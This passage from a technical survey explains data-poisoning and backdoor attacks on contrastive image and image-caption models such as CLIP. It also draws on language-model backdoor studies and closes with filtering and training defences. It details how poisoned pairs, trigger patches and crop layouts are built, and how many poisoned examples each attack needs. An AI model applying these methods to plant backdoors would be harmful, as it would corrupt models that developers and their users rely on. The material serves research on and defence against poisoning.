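The angle brackets denote the inner product, which equals the cosine when embeddings have length 1. This method needs no labelled images. To build a linear probe, the developer embeds a set of labelled images and trains a simple classifier that scores each class by a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The probe never uses the text encoder, so poison can affect it only by changing the image encoder.

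### One photograph, many captions

Carlini and Terzis start with a target image $x'$ and a wrong class, such as "basketball". They collect a set $C$ of captions that fit the class and pair every one of them with the same image:

$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

The number of captions is the poison budget. The attacker can find captions most easily by searching the training set for the class name. Some will contain the class name but describe a different object, such as a basketball hoop on a rural house, but most are good enough for the attack to work. The attacker can also use the 80 templates that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. This assumes that the attacker knows how the classifier will word its classes.

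Dataset builders often remove duplicate images, but their filters are meant to remove clutter rather than stop an attacker who posts the same photograph many times. Carlini and Terzis found that adding faint noise to each copy, or a few extra words to the captions, got the copies past exact-match filters without weakening the attack.

The captions have to vary because changing either encoder can lower the loss. In the example above, the loss would fall just as far if the caption's embedding moved towards the photograph's. If an attacker repeated a single caption, this might happen. That caption would end up near pictures of dogs, the dog photograph would keep its correct embedding, and a classifier that used the words "a photo of a basketball" would be unaffected. With many different captions, the text encoder would have to move all of them away from the pictures of basketballs that clean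 pairs match them with, so it is easier for training to move the one photograph's embedding.

Carlini and Terzis argued this but did not compare varied captions with repeated ones. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later supplied some evidence in *ToxicTextCLIP*. They attacked 24 target images with 35 machine-written captions each (0.0035% of a million training pairs). Eighteen of the attacks succeeded with captions from an ordinary text generator, and 23 succeeded after the researchers made the generator produce more varied text and discarded near-duplicates. With only 24 images, that difference could be chance, but the same change also raised the success rates of two related backdoors by about 15 percentage points.

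### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained an open-source version of CLIP that used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, as its image encoder. They used two datasets of captioned web images: Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. They trained each model for 30 passes through the data, which took about 100 GPU-hours on the smaller dataset and 600 on the larger. For each attack, they picked a random target image and a random ImageNet class out of 1,000, then planted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. A single model could be poisoned for several target images, so 32 models were enough to test every number of pairs.

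In zero-shot classification, three poisoned pairs (0.0001% of the training data) succeeded 40% of the time against models trained on Conceptual Captions. This rate was measured on 32 models, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. On the YFCC subset, 15 poisoned pairs (also 0.0001%) succeeded 20% of the time. The models' ordinary accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

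The linear probes, trained on 50,000 ImageNet images, failed in exactly the same cases as zero-shot classification. This suggests the poison had changed the image encoder, as the attack requires.

The choice of captions also affects the success rate. In a comparison by Yao and colleagues, their method succeeded for 23 of the 24 images, against 15 for an earlier attack that took existing captions for the wrong class without selecting among them. Their method favours captions whose background suits the class, such as one that places a refrigerator in a kitchen among dish cabinets rather than one about a girl leaning on it. Their captions also solve a shortage, since more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 usable captions in a sample of a million pairs.

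### From one photograph to any photograph

To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis change only the images. Instead of repeating one photograph, they take a different photograph $x_i$ for each poisoned pair and add the same small patch $b$:

$$P = \{(x_i \oplus b,\, c) : c \in C\}$$

The photographs share only the patch, so the simplest way for the model to match them all with basketball captions is to associate the patch with basketball. The patch was a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard, covering about 0.5% of a 224-by-224 image. The captions in these experiments came only from the training data, so the attacker did not need to know CLIP's templates.

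A backdoor needs far more poison than an attack on one image. Carlini and Terzis tried 150 to 1,500 poisoned pairs (0.005% to 0.05%) in Conceptual Captions. With 300 pairs (0.01%), zero-shot classification assigned the attacker's label to half of the images with the patch. The experiments took roughly 10,000 GPU-hours because each model could carry only one backdoor. In some cases the backdoor fooled zero-shot classification but not a linear probe on the same encoder, and Carlini and Terzis did not find out why.

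The trigger can also be in the text. Yao and colleagues added the rare string "zx" to 100 captions that described other things but were paired with pictures of boats, in a training set of a million pairs (0.01%). After training, when a caption ending in "zx" was used as an image search query, the top result was a boat 93% of the time. A backdoor like this would matter most for image search and for image generators that rely on a CLIP text encoder.

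### The backdoor z-score

To study what makes a backdoor succeed without training 32 models for every setting, Carlini and Terzis needed a less noisy measure than the success rate. They looked at how similar the embeddings of two unrelated images become when both carry the patch. Their backdoor z-score, as printed, is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Mean}\,\langle f(u \oplus b), f(v \oplus b)\rangle - \operatorname{Mean}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{Var}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}$$

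where $u$ and $v$ range over the images in a dataset. The numerator is the increase in average similarity that the patch causes. The denominator is the variance in similarity between ordinary images.

The paper's formula for the z-score divides by the variance, but the reported scores almost certainly use the standard deviation, as the name "z-score" implies. In one poisoned model, ordinary images had a typical similarity of 0.1 and images with the patch had 0.78, a gap reported as five standard deviations. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 and a variance of about 0.018. Dividing the gap of 0.68 by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the reported scores stay below 6.

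The score was stable enough that eight models per setting were sufficient. Carlini and Terzis justify the score by showing that the more similar two embeddings are, the more likely the two images are to belong to the same class. But the score only measures whether images with the patch cluster together. A model could score highly and still place the cluster near a class the attacker did not want, so the score cannot replace the success rate.

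### Patch placement, patch size and model size

The best place for the patch depends on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs (0.0025%), always putting the patch in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while placing it randomly gave a score near zero because the model had too few examples to learn that the patch mattered wherever it appeared. Above about 300 pairs (0.01%), random placement worked much better. It also let the attacker put the patch anywhere on a new image, whereas a backdoor trained on one corner weakened when the patch moved.

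With 75 poisoned pairs, a 2-by-2-pixel patch had no effect. The attack began to work at 4 by 4 and improved up to 16 by 16. A 32-by-32 patch was no better and possibly slightly worse.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. At 5 million, scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 across runs, and at 30 million every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found the same tendency in existing language models adapted with small add-ons. A reliable backdoor required 23 poisoned examples (4.2%) in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

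### Replications

Huang and colleagues repeated the attacks on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still online. With 0.01% of the data poisoned (about 230 pairs), both the single-image attack and the patch backdoor succeeded 100% of the time against a ResNet-50. The backdoor result is not directly comparable with the original 50%, because Huang and colleagues used CLIP-style templates as captions, which resemble the zero-shot classifier's descriptions, and their target class was always "banana", a common word in the dataset.

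Success rates varied widely with the trigger and the type of network. Huang and colleagues tried five other triggers, including a photo filter and a faint overlaid cartoon, with 0.1% of the data poisoned (about 2,300 pairs). Success rates ranged from 67% to 98% on the ResNet-50 and from 12% to 96% on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. They also tested an attack that kept the captions truthful by adding the patch only to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. With about 1,600 pairs (0.07%), it succeeded 95% of the time on the ResNet-50 but only 19% on the transformer.

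They may also have found a backdoor that nobody planted. Conceptual Captions contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake (about 0.03% of the dataset), all with the same caption. They used optimisation to search for a pattern that would make the model match any image to that caption. The pattern it found looked like the cake and worked on 92% of test images for their own model, and on 99% for a public model trained on a related, larger dataset. Some of that success may come from the optimisation, which can also find patterns that fool a clean model. Still, the resemblance to the cake suggests that ordinary repetition on the web can have the same effect as an attack.

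Newer attacks still assume that an attacker can add pairs to the training data. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes how an attacker can backdoor a model by adding pairs to a public dataset, or by poisoning a model during training and then publishing it. It treats the first route as more realistic because developers cannot thoroughly clean such large datasets.

### Does the count or the share decide success?

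Developers can weaken a poisoning attack by collecting more clean data if the attack's success depends on the share of data that is poisoned. If success depends instead on the number of poisoned examples, a larger dataset does not help and gives attackers more places to plant them.

Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor's strength hardly changed, even though their share of the dataset fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it held steady up to a million pairs (0.0075%) but weakened at 2 million and at 3 million (0.0025%). Carlini and Terzis suggest that extra clean data makes no difference once the model has trained on the poisoned pairs often enough. However, the results with 75 pairs show that the number needed can depend on the size of the dataset.

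The single-image attacks are no clearer. Three pairs in 3 million and 15 in 15 million are the same share, but the second attack succeeded half as often. If only the count mattered, it should have done better. The difference could be due to chance or to YFCC's noisier captions, which also made Yao and colleagues' backdoors harder to plant. Yao and colleagues also increased the size of the dataset while keeping the poisoned share fixed. Success rose quickly as the number of poisoned pairs grew, then levelled off. The same share can therefore produce different success rates, but this test cannot show that the amount of clean data is irrelevant, because that grew too.

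The evidence from language models is stronger. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, and they also ran several smaller experiments. In one, they continued the pretraining of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs and also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor.

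| Experiment | Clean data | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, CLIP | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | 300 (0.6% to 0.01%) | About equally strong throughout |
| Carlini and Terzis, CLIP | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | 75 (0.15% to 0.0025%) | Weaker above 1 million pairs |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 12 billion to 260 billion tokens | 250 (0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens) | Worked at every size |
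| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 (5–9% to 0.05–0.09%) | Passed 80% success at every size |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | 795 to 3,181 examples | Under 750 (up to about 49%) | Never worked |

Souly and colleagues also fitted equations to their results. For fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the success rate with $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$ was approximately

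$$0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this equation, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Dataset size therefore has very little effect, and the pretraining equation did not include it. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced different equations, so these should be read as summaries of the experiments rather than general laws.

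The table also shows that the number of poisoned examples needed varies between experiments. It was 50 to 90 in one fine-tuning experiment and at least 750 in another, which used a different behaviour and model. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, from the lowest to the highest value they tried, the number fell from 90 to 20. Models needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, perhaps because learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates. In Carlini and Terzis's main backdoor experiment, 300 poisoned pairs were spread over about 2,900 batches, so a poisoned pair was usually the only one in its batch.

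### Why a small share can be enough

A plausible explanation is that almost no clean images contain the checkerboard patch, so adding millions of clean images to the training data does little to weaken the backdoor's link between the patch and basketball.

Damage to a model's general performance seems to work differently, because every clean example helps to repair it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the text was corrupted. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that depended on model size and training length. The corrupted shares were larger than those in backdoor studies. Because the total amount of text was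 the same within each comparison, the number of corrupted examples rose with their share, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives how the trigger strength $\alpha$ needed for a given success rate depends on the poisoned share $\pi$ in a very simple two-class classifier. If the classifier can only weigh features fixed in advance, $\alpha$ is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, as real neural networks can, $\alpha$ is proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$. An attacker who poisons a share 100 times smaller then needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, instead of 10 times. In experiments with neural networks on small image datasets, attackers had the same advantage against models that learn their features.

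This helps explain why poisoning a small share of the data works, but it does not show that only the number of poisoned examples matters. If that number stays fixed while the dataset grows 20-fold, the formula still requires a trigger about twice as strong. The analysis also assumes unlimited training data, so it cannot give a minimum number of examples.

### Scales that nobody has tested

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, states that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset. This is a fair summary for language models at the sizes tested so far, but it goes beyond the evidence for captioned images. The fixed-count experiment stopped at 3 million pairs, while OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million. 300 poisoned pairs would make up 0.000075% of a dataset that size, one-fiftieth of the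 share at which 75 pairs had already begun to lose their effect.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M and showed that attacks at that scale are possible. But they reported results for only one number of replaced images and one kind of attack, so the experiment doesn't show the minimum number needed or how it grows with the dataset. It also provides no evidence about backdoors, which needed about a hundred times as many pairs as single-image attacks in the smaller experiments.

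Developers usually increase model size and dataset size together, which makes extrapolation harder. Larger models seem to learn backdoors from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean data. Souly and colleagues partly separated the two effects by training their two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Poisoning with 250 documents still worked, but the amount of text varied only fourfold. Carlini and Terzis varied dataset size and model size in separate experiments, and their largest model had about 30 million parameters.

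A planted backdoor may also disappear before release. Souly and colleagues further trained their poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2,000 German questions answered in English, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. But developers of a real system would not know which behaviour to train against. The experiments also do not show how many poisoned examples would survive the full training of a commercial model.

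## Backdoors in contrastive models trained on images alone

Contrastive training on images alone treats two random crops of the same picture as a matching pair. An attacker cannot name the wrong class because there are no captions, and can influence only what those crops are likely to contain.

### Two crops of one picture

SimCLR, a contrastive method from 2020, takes two random crops of each training image, resizes them to the same dimensions, and randomly changes their colours, sharpness or orientation. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) used crops covering 8% to 100% of the image. SimCLR's loss has the same form as the one for captions, with the second crop in place of the caption. MoCo v2, another common method, works similarly. BYOL and SimSiam drop the part of the loss that pushes different images apart, but they still match two crops.

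Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify any picture containing a small coloured square as a dog. They put a dog and the square into one image and post it where a developer will collect it. On some passes through the data, one crop shows only the dog and the other only the square. Training treats the two crops as a match and moves their embeddings closer together. Clean photographs of dogs keep the dog's embedding near those of other dogs, so the square's embedding eventually ends up there too. When someone later trains a classifier on the embeddings of correctly labelled photographs, it labels that region "dog", including the pictures with the square that fall inside it.

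Liu and colleagues tested how much their attack relies on random cropping by training without it. The attack's success rate fell from 8 in 10 attempts to 1 in 10. But the accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder also fell, from 72% to 39%, so developers can't simply give up cropping.

### Why the layout matters

Take an image 200 pixels wide and 100 high. A dog fills the left half, and a 20-pixel square trigger sits in the centre of the right half. Training takes square crops 60 pixels on a side, so a crop's left edge can fall anywhere from 0 to 140. The crop shows only the dog if its left edge is between 0 and 40. It shows the whole trigger and none of the dog if the edge is between 100 and 140. The vertical position makes no difference here. Since either crop can be the one with the dog, the chance of a useful pair is

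$$2 \times \frac{40}{140} \times \frac{40}{140} \approx 0.16.$$

Small changes to the layout reduce this chance considerably:

| Layout | Chance of a useful pair |
|---|---|
| Dog at the left, trigger in the centre of the remaining space, image 200 pixels wide | 16% |
| Same, with the trigger moved 20 pixels to the right | 8% |
| Same as the first, but 180 pixels wide | 11% |
| Same as the first, but 300 pixels wide | 6% |
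| Dog in the middle of a 200-pixel image | 0% |

The last layout fails because only 50 pixels remain on either side of the dog, so every 60-pixel crop includes part of it.

Real crops vary in size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, average over all sizes $s$ up to the image's shorter side $S$:

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

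Here $p_1$ is the probability that one crop lies entirely within the object, and $p_2$ is the probability that the other contains the whole trigger and none of the object. They proved that the object should go at the left or right edge of the image, with the trigger in the centre of the remaining space and no spare background above or below the object. They then found numerically that the image should be about twice as wide as the object. The same rules apply, with width and height swapped, when the object is above or below the trigger.

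### Four ways to build the poison

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues described the earliest of these attacks in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). They pasted a trigger, a 50-by-50-pixel square, at random positions on half of the photographs of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, without separating it from the object. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. They then trained a classifier on the embeddings with 1% of the labels and added the trigger to the test images. On average over ten combinations of class and trigger, the classifier assigned the attacker's class to 461 images with MoCo v2 and 1,442 with BYOL, or about 9% and 29% of the images from other classes. Results varied widely between combinations, from 289 to 3,682 images for BYOL. Filters such as PatchSearch, from *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised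 Learning* (2023), try to remove poisoned images before training.

Saha and colleagues also ran a control that complicates the crop explanation. They put the trigger in only one of the two matching views. The number of misclassified images fell from 461 to 52, not far above the 23 for a clean model, which suggests that pairing a trigger with a clean view of the object is not enough. They concluded that their attack works because the trigger appears in both views. It looks nearly the same each time, so the encoder learns to detect it and treats it as a feature of the class.

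The two explanations are compatible. In the control, both views still showed the same photograph, so the encoder could match them without using the trigger. When the layout separates the trigger from the object, one crop contains the trigger and no part of the object, which makes the trigger the most reliable clue to the match.

PoisonedEncoder, the attack by Liu and colleagues, joins two whole pictures side by side or one above the other. In its main version, targeted poisoning, one picture is the photograph the attacker wants misclassified, and the other comes from the class the attacker wants it assigned to. With 500 joined images (1%) in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the later task was classifying STL-10 photographs, 9 of 10 for detecting face masks and 5 of 10 for classifying satellite images. Mask detection has only two classes, so a wrong answer is easier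 to get. Using all four arrangements (left, right, above and below) helped, since no single arrangement succeeded more than 6 times in 10 on STL-10. Carlini's chain of blended images, with the same number of poisoned images, succeeded 5, 6 and 2 times out of 10 on the three tasks.

To create a backdoor, Liu and colleagues put a trigger on images from other classes and joined each to an image from the target class. The backdoor succeeded on 96.5% of STL-10 test images, although its 10-by-10-pixel trigger covered about a tenth of each small image.

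CorruptEncoder, from Zhang and colleagues, needs far fewer photographs of the target class. The attacker cuts the object out of as few as three photographs and pastes it onto many unrelated backgrounds, using the layout derived above. Varying the backgrounds stops the encoder from associating the trigger with the scenery in the original photographs.

The table compares the attacks using results from their original experiments. The training methods and later tasks differ, so the success rates are only roughly comparable.

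| Attack | Pictures the attacker needs | Poisoned images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | About 650 from the target class | About 650 (0.5%) of ImageNet-100 | 9% to 29%, by training method |
| PoisonedEncoder, one chosen photograph | That photograph and 50 from the wanted class | 500 (1%) of CIFAR-10 | 50% to 90%, by later task |
| PoisonedEncoder, backdoor | 50 from the target class and 500 others | 500 (1%) of CIFAR-10 | 96.5% |
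| CorruptEncoder | 3 from the target class and some backgrounds | About 650 (0.5%) of an ImageNet subset | 72% to 96%, by later task |
| Noisy alignment | About 650 from the target class and 650 others | About 650 (0.5%) of ImageNet-100 | 65% to 97%, by training method |

These attackers do not need to know the encoder's architecture or training method, but they must guess a class that someone will later want to recognise.

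### What noisy alignment changes

A backdoor has to work on images that already contain prominent objects. If someone adds the trigger to a photograph of a panda, the embedding may still mostly reflect the panda. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) try to make the encoder ignore the panda whenever the trigger is present.

Let $u$ be the embedding of a picture from the target class, scaled to length 1, and let $v$ be the embedding of the panda with the trigger. They split $v$ into a part that points along $u$, with length $\alpha = v^\top u$, and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The similarity between the two embeddings is then

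$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}.$$

An attack can increase $\alpha$ or shrink the remainder, which carries the information about the panda. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.5 while the remainder shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, the similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

To get this effect from data alone, Chen and colleagues place a picture from the target class next to an ordinary photograph with the trigger at its centre. If the target class is dogs, training matches a dog with a panda and the trigger in one image, and with a sofa and the trigger in another. The ordinary photographs share only the trigger, so the encoder learns to rely on it and suppress everything else. They calculate that the attack works best when the two pictures are the same size, touch each other and fill the whole image.

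This attack is close to the backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder, which also joined triggered images to images of the target class. Chen and colleagues mainly add the explanation, the derived layout and a wider variety of images. On ImageNet-100, their attack succeeded on 84.8% of test images with MoCo v2, 71.4% with BYOL, 97.1% with SimSiam and 64.8% with SimCLR. It still worked more than half the time with 0.2% of the data poisoned (about 260 images). On CIFAR-10, it succeeded between 73% and 86% of the time with about 2,500 poisoned images. The paper gives this as 0.5% of the data, but it is 5% of the 50,000 images.

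When the researchers controlled the training and chose the encoder's training pairs themselves, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-100 was at least 96% with every method. Random cropping therefore still lowers the attack's success rate.

### Results outside the original experiments

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks under the same conditions in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. They were the four above, CTRL, which adds a faint frequency pattern, and BLTO, which trains a network to generate the trigger. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 (about 500 images), with "truck" as the target class, and trained encoders with four methods. Random guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

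| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Result on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 13% to 39% | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | About 10% | Not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | About 10% | Not tested |
| CTRL | About 10% to 98% | Near chance |
| BLTO | 91% to 93% | About 10 points lower than on CIFAR-10 |
| Noisy alignment | 88% to nearly 100% | About 85% to nearly 100% |

Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder to a hidden assumption that the target class is absent from the pretraining data. When the class is present, they argue, its many clean pictures interfere with the backdoor. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CorruptEncoder achieved its 96% success rate with the same 100 classes in pretraining and the later task, and PoisonedEncoder's backdoor targeted airplanes, one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Some of the difference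 in results may arise because Dai and colleagues scored the encoders themselves rather than a classifier for a task chosen by the attacker.

Poisoning added little to BLTO's high scores on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's triggers fooled clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time, because the triggers themselves resemble the target class.

Results vary between studies even when the attack and the kind of encoder are the same. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 or a similar subset, the method of Saha and colleagues had a success rate of about 9% in their own experiments, 5.5% in those of Zhang and colleagues, 50.9% in those of Chen and colleagues, and close to chance in those of Dai and colleagues. The encoders varied in quality, and the more accurate ones may learn triggers better, but none of these studies isolated that effect. CorruptEncoder's success rate with MoCo v2 fell from 96%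 in the original paper to 55% when Chen and colleagues ran an improved version. Noisy alignment is the only one of the four main attacks that an independent group has found to work well with every method and dataset it tried.

A backdoor too weak for an attacker may still be useful to a dataset's owner. Dai and colleagues propose planting triggered images in a dataset before releasing it, as a watermark. To check whether a model trained on the dataset, the owner gives it pictures from various classes with and without the trigger, then computes how much the trigger raises the average similarity between the model's outputs. This increase is the numerator of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor z-score. A large increase suggests the model has learned the trigger, even if it rarely outputs the target class.

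On CIFAR-10, Saha and colleagues' patch gave values of 0.05 to 0.16 for encoders trained on the watermarked data and 0.02 to 0.06 for the others. On ImageNet-100, the signal disappeared. With noisy alignment, encoders trained on the watermarked data scored at least 0.14 on both datasets, and no other encoder scored much above 0.10. Each dataset had only 4 watermarked encoders and 12 others. The signal was also unreliable when a model returned only its chosen label, and the joined pictures are visibly altered.

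### Attacking a model that only groups images

A contrastive clustering model sorts unlabelled images into groups itself, so there is no later classifier to mislead. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* describes how the training objective can reinforce a trigger in two ways. The first part of the loss matches two views of each image, so the encoder learns to detect a trigger that survives in both. The second part makes each group contain the same images under either view. Images with similar embeddings dominated by the trigger therefore end up in the same group.

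In the main experiments, each class had its own trigger during training. At test time, the researchers added another class's trigger to each image. They measured clustering accuracy, the share of images placed in the group for their true class.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy with wrong triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 650 (5%) | 88.9% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-10 | 1,300 (10%) | 88.4% | 73.3% |
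| ImageNet-10 | 2,600 (20%) | 90.2% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 975 (5%) | 40.5% | 16.7% |
| STL-10 | 650 (5%) | 78.7% | 9.3% |

The triggers alone lowered a clean model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the damage came from training on the poisoned data. With 10% of ImageNet-10 poisoned, three other clustering models fell from about 90% accuracy to between 29% and 71% on triggered images.

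These budgets are 10 to 40 times the 0.5% used against encoders, and the goal is easier because the attacker only has to disrupt the grouping, without choosing where each image goes. The attack does not require labels, but the researchers used the true classes to assign triggers. An attacker without labels would have to sort the images by eye or use a single trigger. When the researchers poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy on triggered images was 80.5%.

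### Why the budgets are larger than for captioned images

Image-only attacks usually poison 0.5% of the training data, fifty times the 0.01% in Carlini and Terzis's caption backdoor. Much of that gap comes from dataset size. Carlini and Terzis's 0.01% was 300 pairs, while 0.5% of ImageNet-100 is about 650 images, so the image-only attacks need roughly twice as many examples. The lower limits are also similar, since 75 caption pairs produced a weak backdoor and about 65 images (0.05%) had almost no effect in Saha and colleagues' experiments.

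Captions still give the attacker an advantage. A caption about basketball links the trigger to the class every time the pair appears in training, whereas a joined image helps only when the crops fall in the right places. Clean captions also link the word "basketball" to the right class, but a pasted object has no such label, and the encoder may not place it near the rest of its class. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in their improved version by adding images that join the pasted object's source photograph to other photographs of the class. Dai and colleagues left caption attacks out of their comparison because choosing a caption is much like choosing a label.

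Chen and colleagues also tried their method on captioned images. They planted 250 pairs among 50,000, which is 0.5% (the paper gives 0.05%). The backdoor succeeded 93% of the time in a model trained from scratch. The result suggests that captions make the attack easier, but the datasets and networks were too different for a precise comparison with the image-only results.

Saha and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt their suggestion that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a much larger dataset. Poisoning about 1,300 images in ImageNet-100 (1%) made the classifier assign the attacker's class to 34% of triggered images from other classes. When they poisoned about 1,300 photographs of Rottweilers in the full ImageNet (0.1%), the classifier labelled only about 2% of triggered test images "Rottweiler". Part of the drop occurred because the full dataset has many similar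 breeds, and the classifier labelled many triggered images as other dogs. The full-ImageNet figure also comes from a single class and trigger.

Saha and colleagues mention SEER, a model trained on a billion Instagram images. Planting a backdoor in such a model might take several hundred poisoned images if success depends on their number, or 5 million if it depends on their share of the training set (0.5%).

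## Defending contrastive pretraining against poisoned data

A developer who suspects a dataset contains poison can filter out the poison before training, train in a way that keeps the model from learning it, or repair the trained model. Filtering usually requires training twice, training that resists poison can reduce accuracy, and repairing the model requires clean data.

### Filtering the data before training

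Huang and colleagues filter a dataset by first training CLIP on all of it, including the poisoned data. They then compute each image's embedding and compare it with the others in a random batch of 1,024. Images with the same trigger form a tight cluster far from everything else. But if only 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned image is the only poisoned image in its batch about 90% of the time ($0.9999^{1023} \approx 0.90$). Its nearest neighbours in the batch are then distant clean images.

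One of their scores measures this isolation. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(q)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours. The score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

If the distance is 0.9 for a poisoned image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. An image surrounded by similar ones scores about 1.

When about 230 of 2.3 million pairs (0.01%) were poisoned, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one 99.86% of the time for the patch backdoor and 99.96% for attacks on a single photograph. But about 3,000 clean images still scored higher than the average patched one, so the developer has to discard many clean pairs to catch the poison. Huang and colleagues removed the top-scoring 10% and retrained from scratch. The success rates of most backdoors fell from between 67% and 100% to below 1%, and accuracy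 barely changed. Some of the discarded images were useless anyway, such as placeholders for pictures that were no longer available.

Scoring took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the first model took about 100 GPU-hours. The scores were less reliable with a vision transformer, where the figure for truthfully captioned poison was only 71%. A developer can avoid this problem by filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any network on the remaining data.

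PatchSearch, from *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, filters data for models trained on images alone. It trains an encoder on the poisoned data, then sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. For each image it examines, it finds the small region that most influenced the image's cluster assignment. It pastes that region onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the original image's cluster. A trigger moves many more of them than an ordinary region, such as a piece of a dog's ear.

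To save time, PatchSearch scores two images per cluster in each round and drops the least suspicious quarter of the clusters from the search, so it examines only about 6% of the dataset. It then uses the 20 most suspicious patches to train a classifier that recognises similar patches, and removes every image the classifier flags.

The main tests used ImageNet-100, with about 650 poisoned images among 127,000 (0.5%). With a vision transformer, PatchSearch found 98.8% of the poisoned images, and about half of the 1,567 images it removed were clean. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 70.2%. On a dataset with no poison, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images and slightly reduced accuracy.

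PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object, so it is poorly suited to patterns spread over the whole image. It also needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. One tested encoder had learned it too weakly for PatchSearch to find the poison, so the researchers used a dataset they had filtered with another model.

Pasting a random piece of another picture into each training image is simpler and helped almost as much. It cut the attack success rate from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised accuracy to 75.6%. This seems to stop the encoder from relying on any one small region. Pasting a black box instead had almost no effect.

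### Keeping images and captions apart during training

RoCLIP tries to prevent a model from learning the false match between a poisoned image and its caption. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, keep a changing pool of captions equal to 2% of the dataset. On every third pass through the data, they match each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A clean photograph of a dog usually gets another caption about dogs. A dog photograph poisoned with a basketball caption usually gets one too, if its embedding is still near those of other dog photographs. RoCLIP also distorts the images and captions throughout training.

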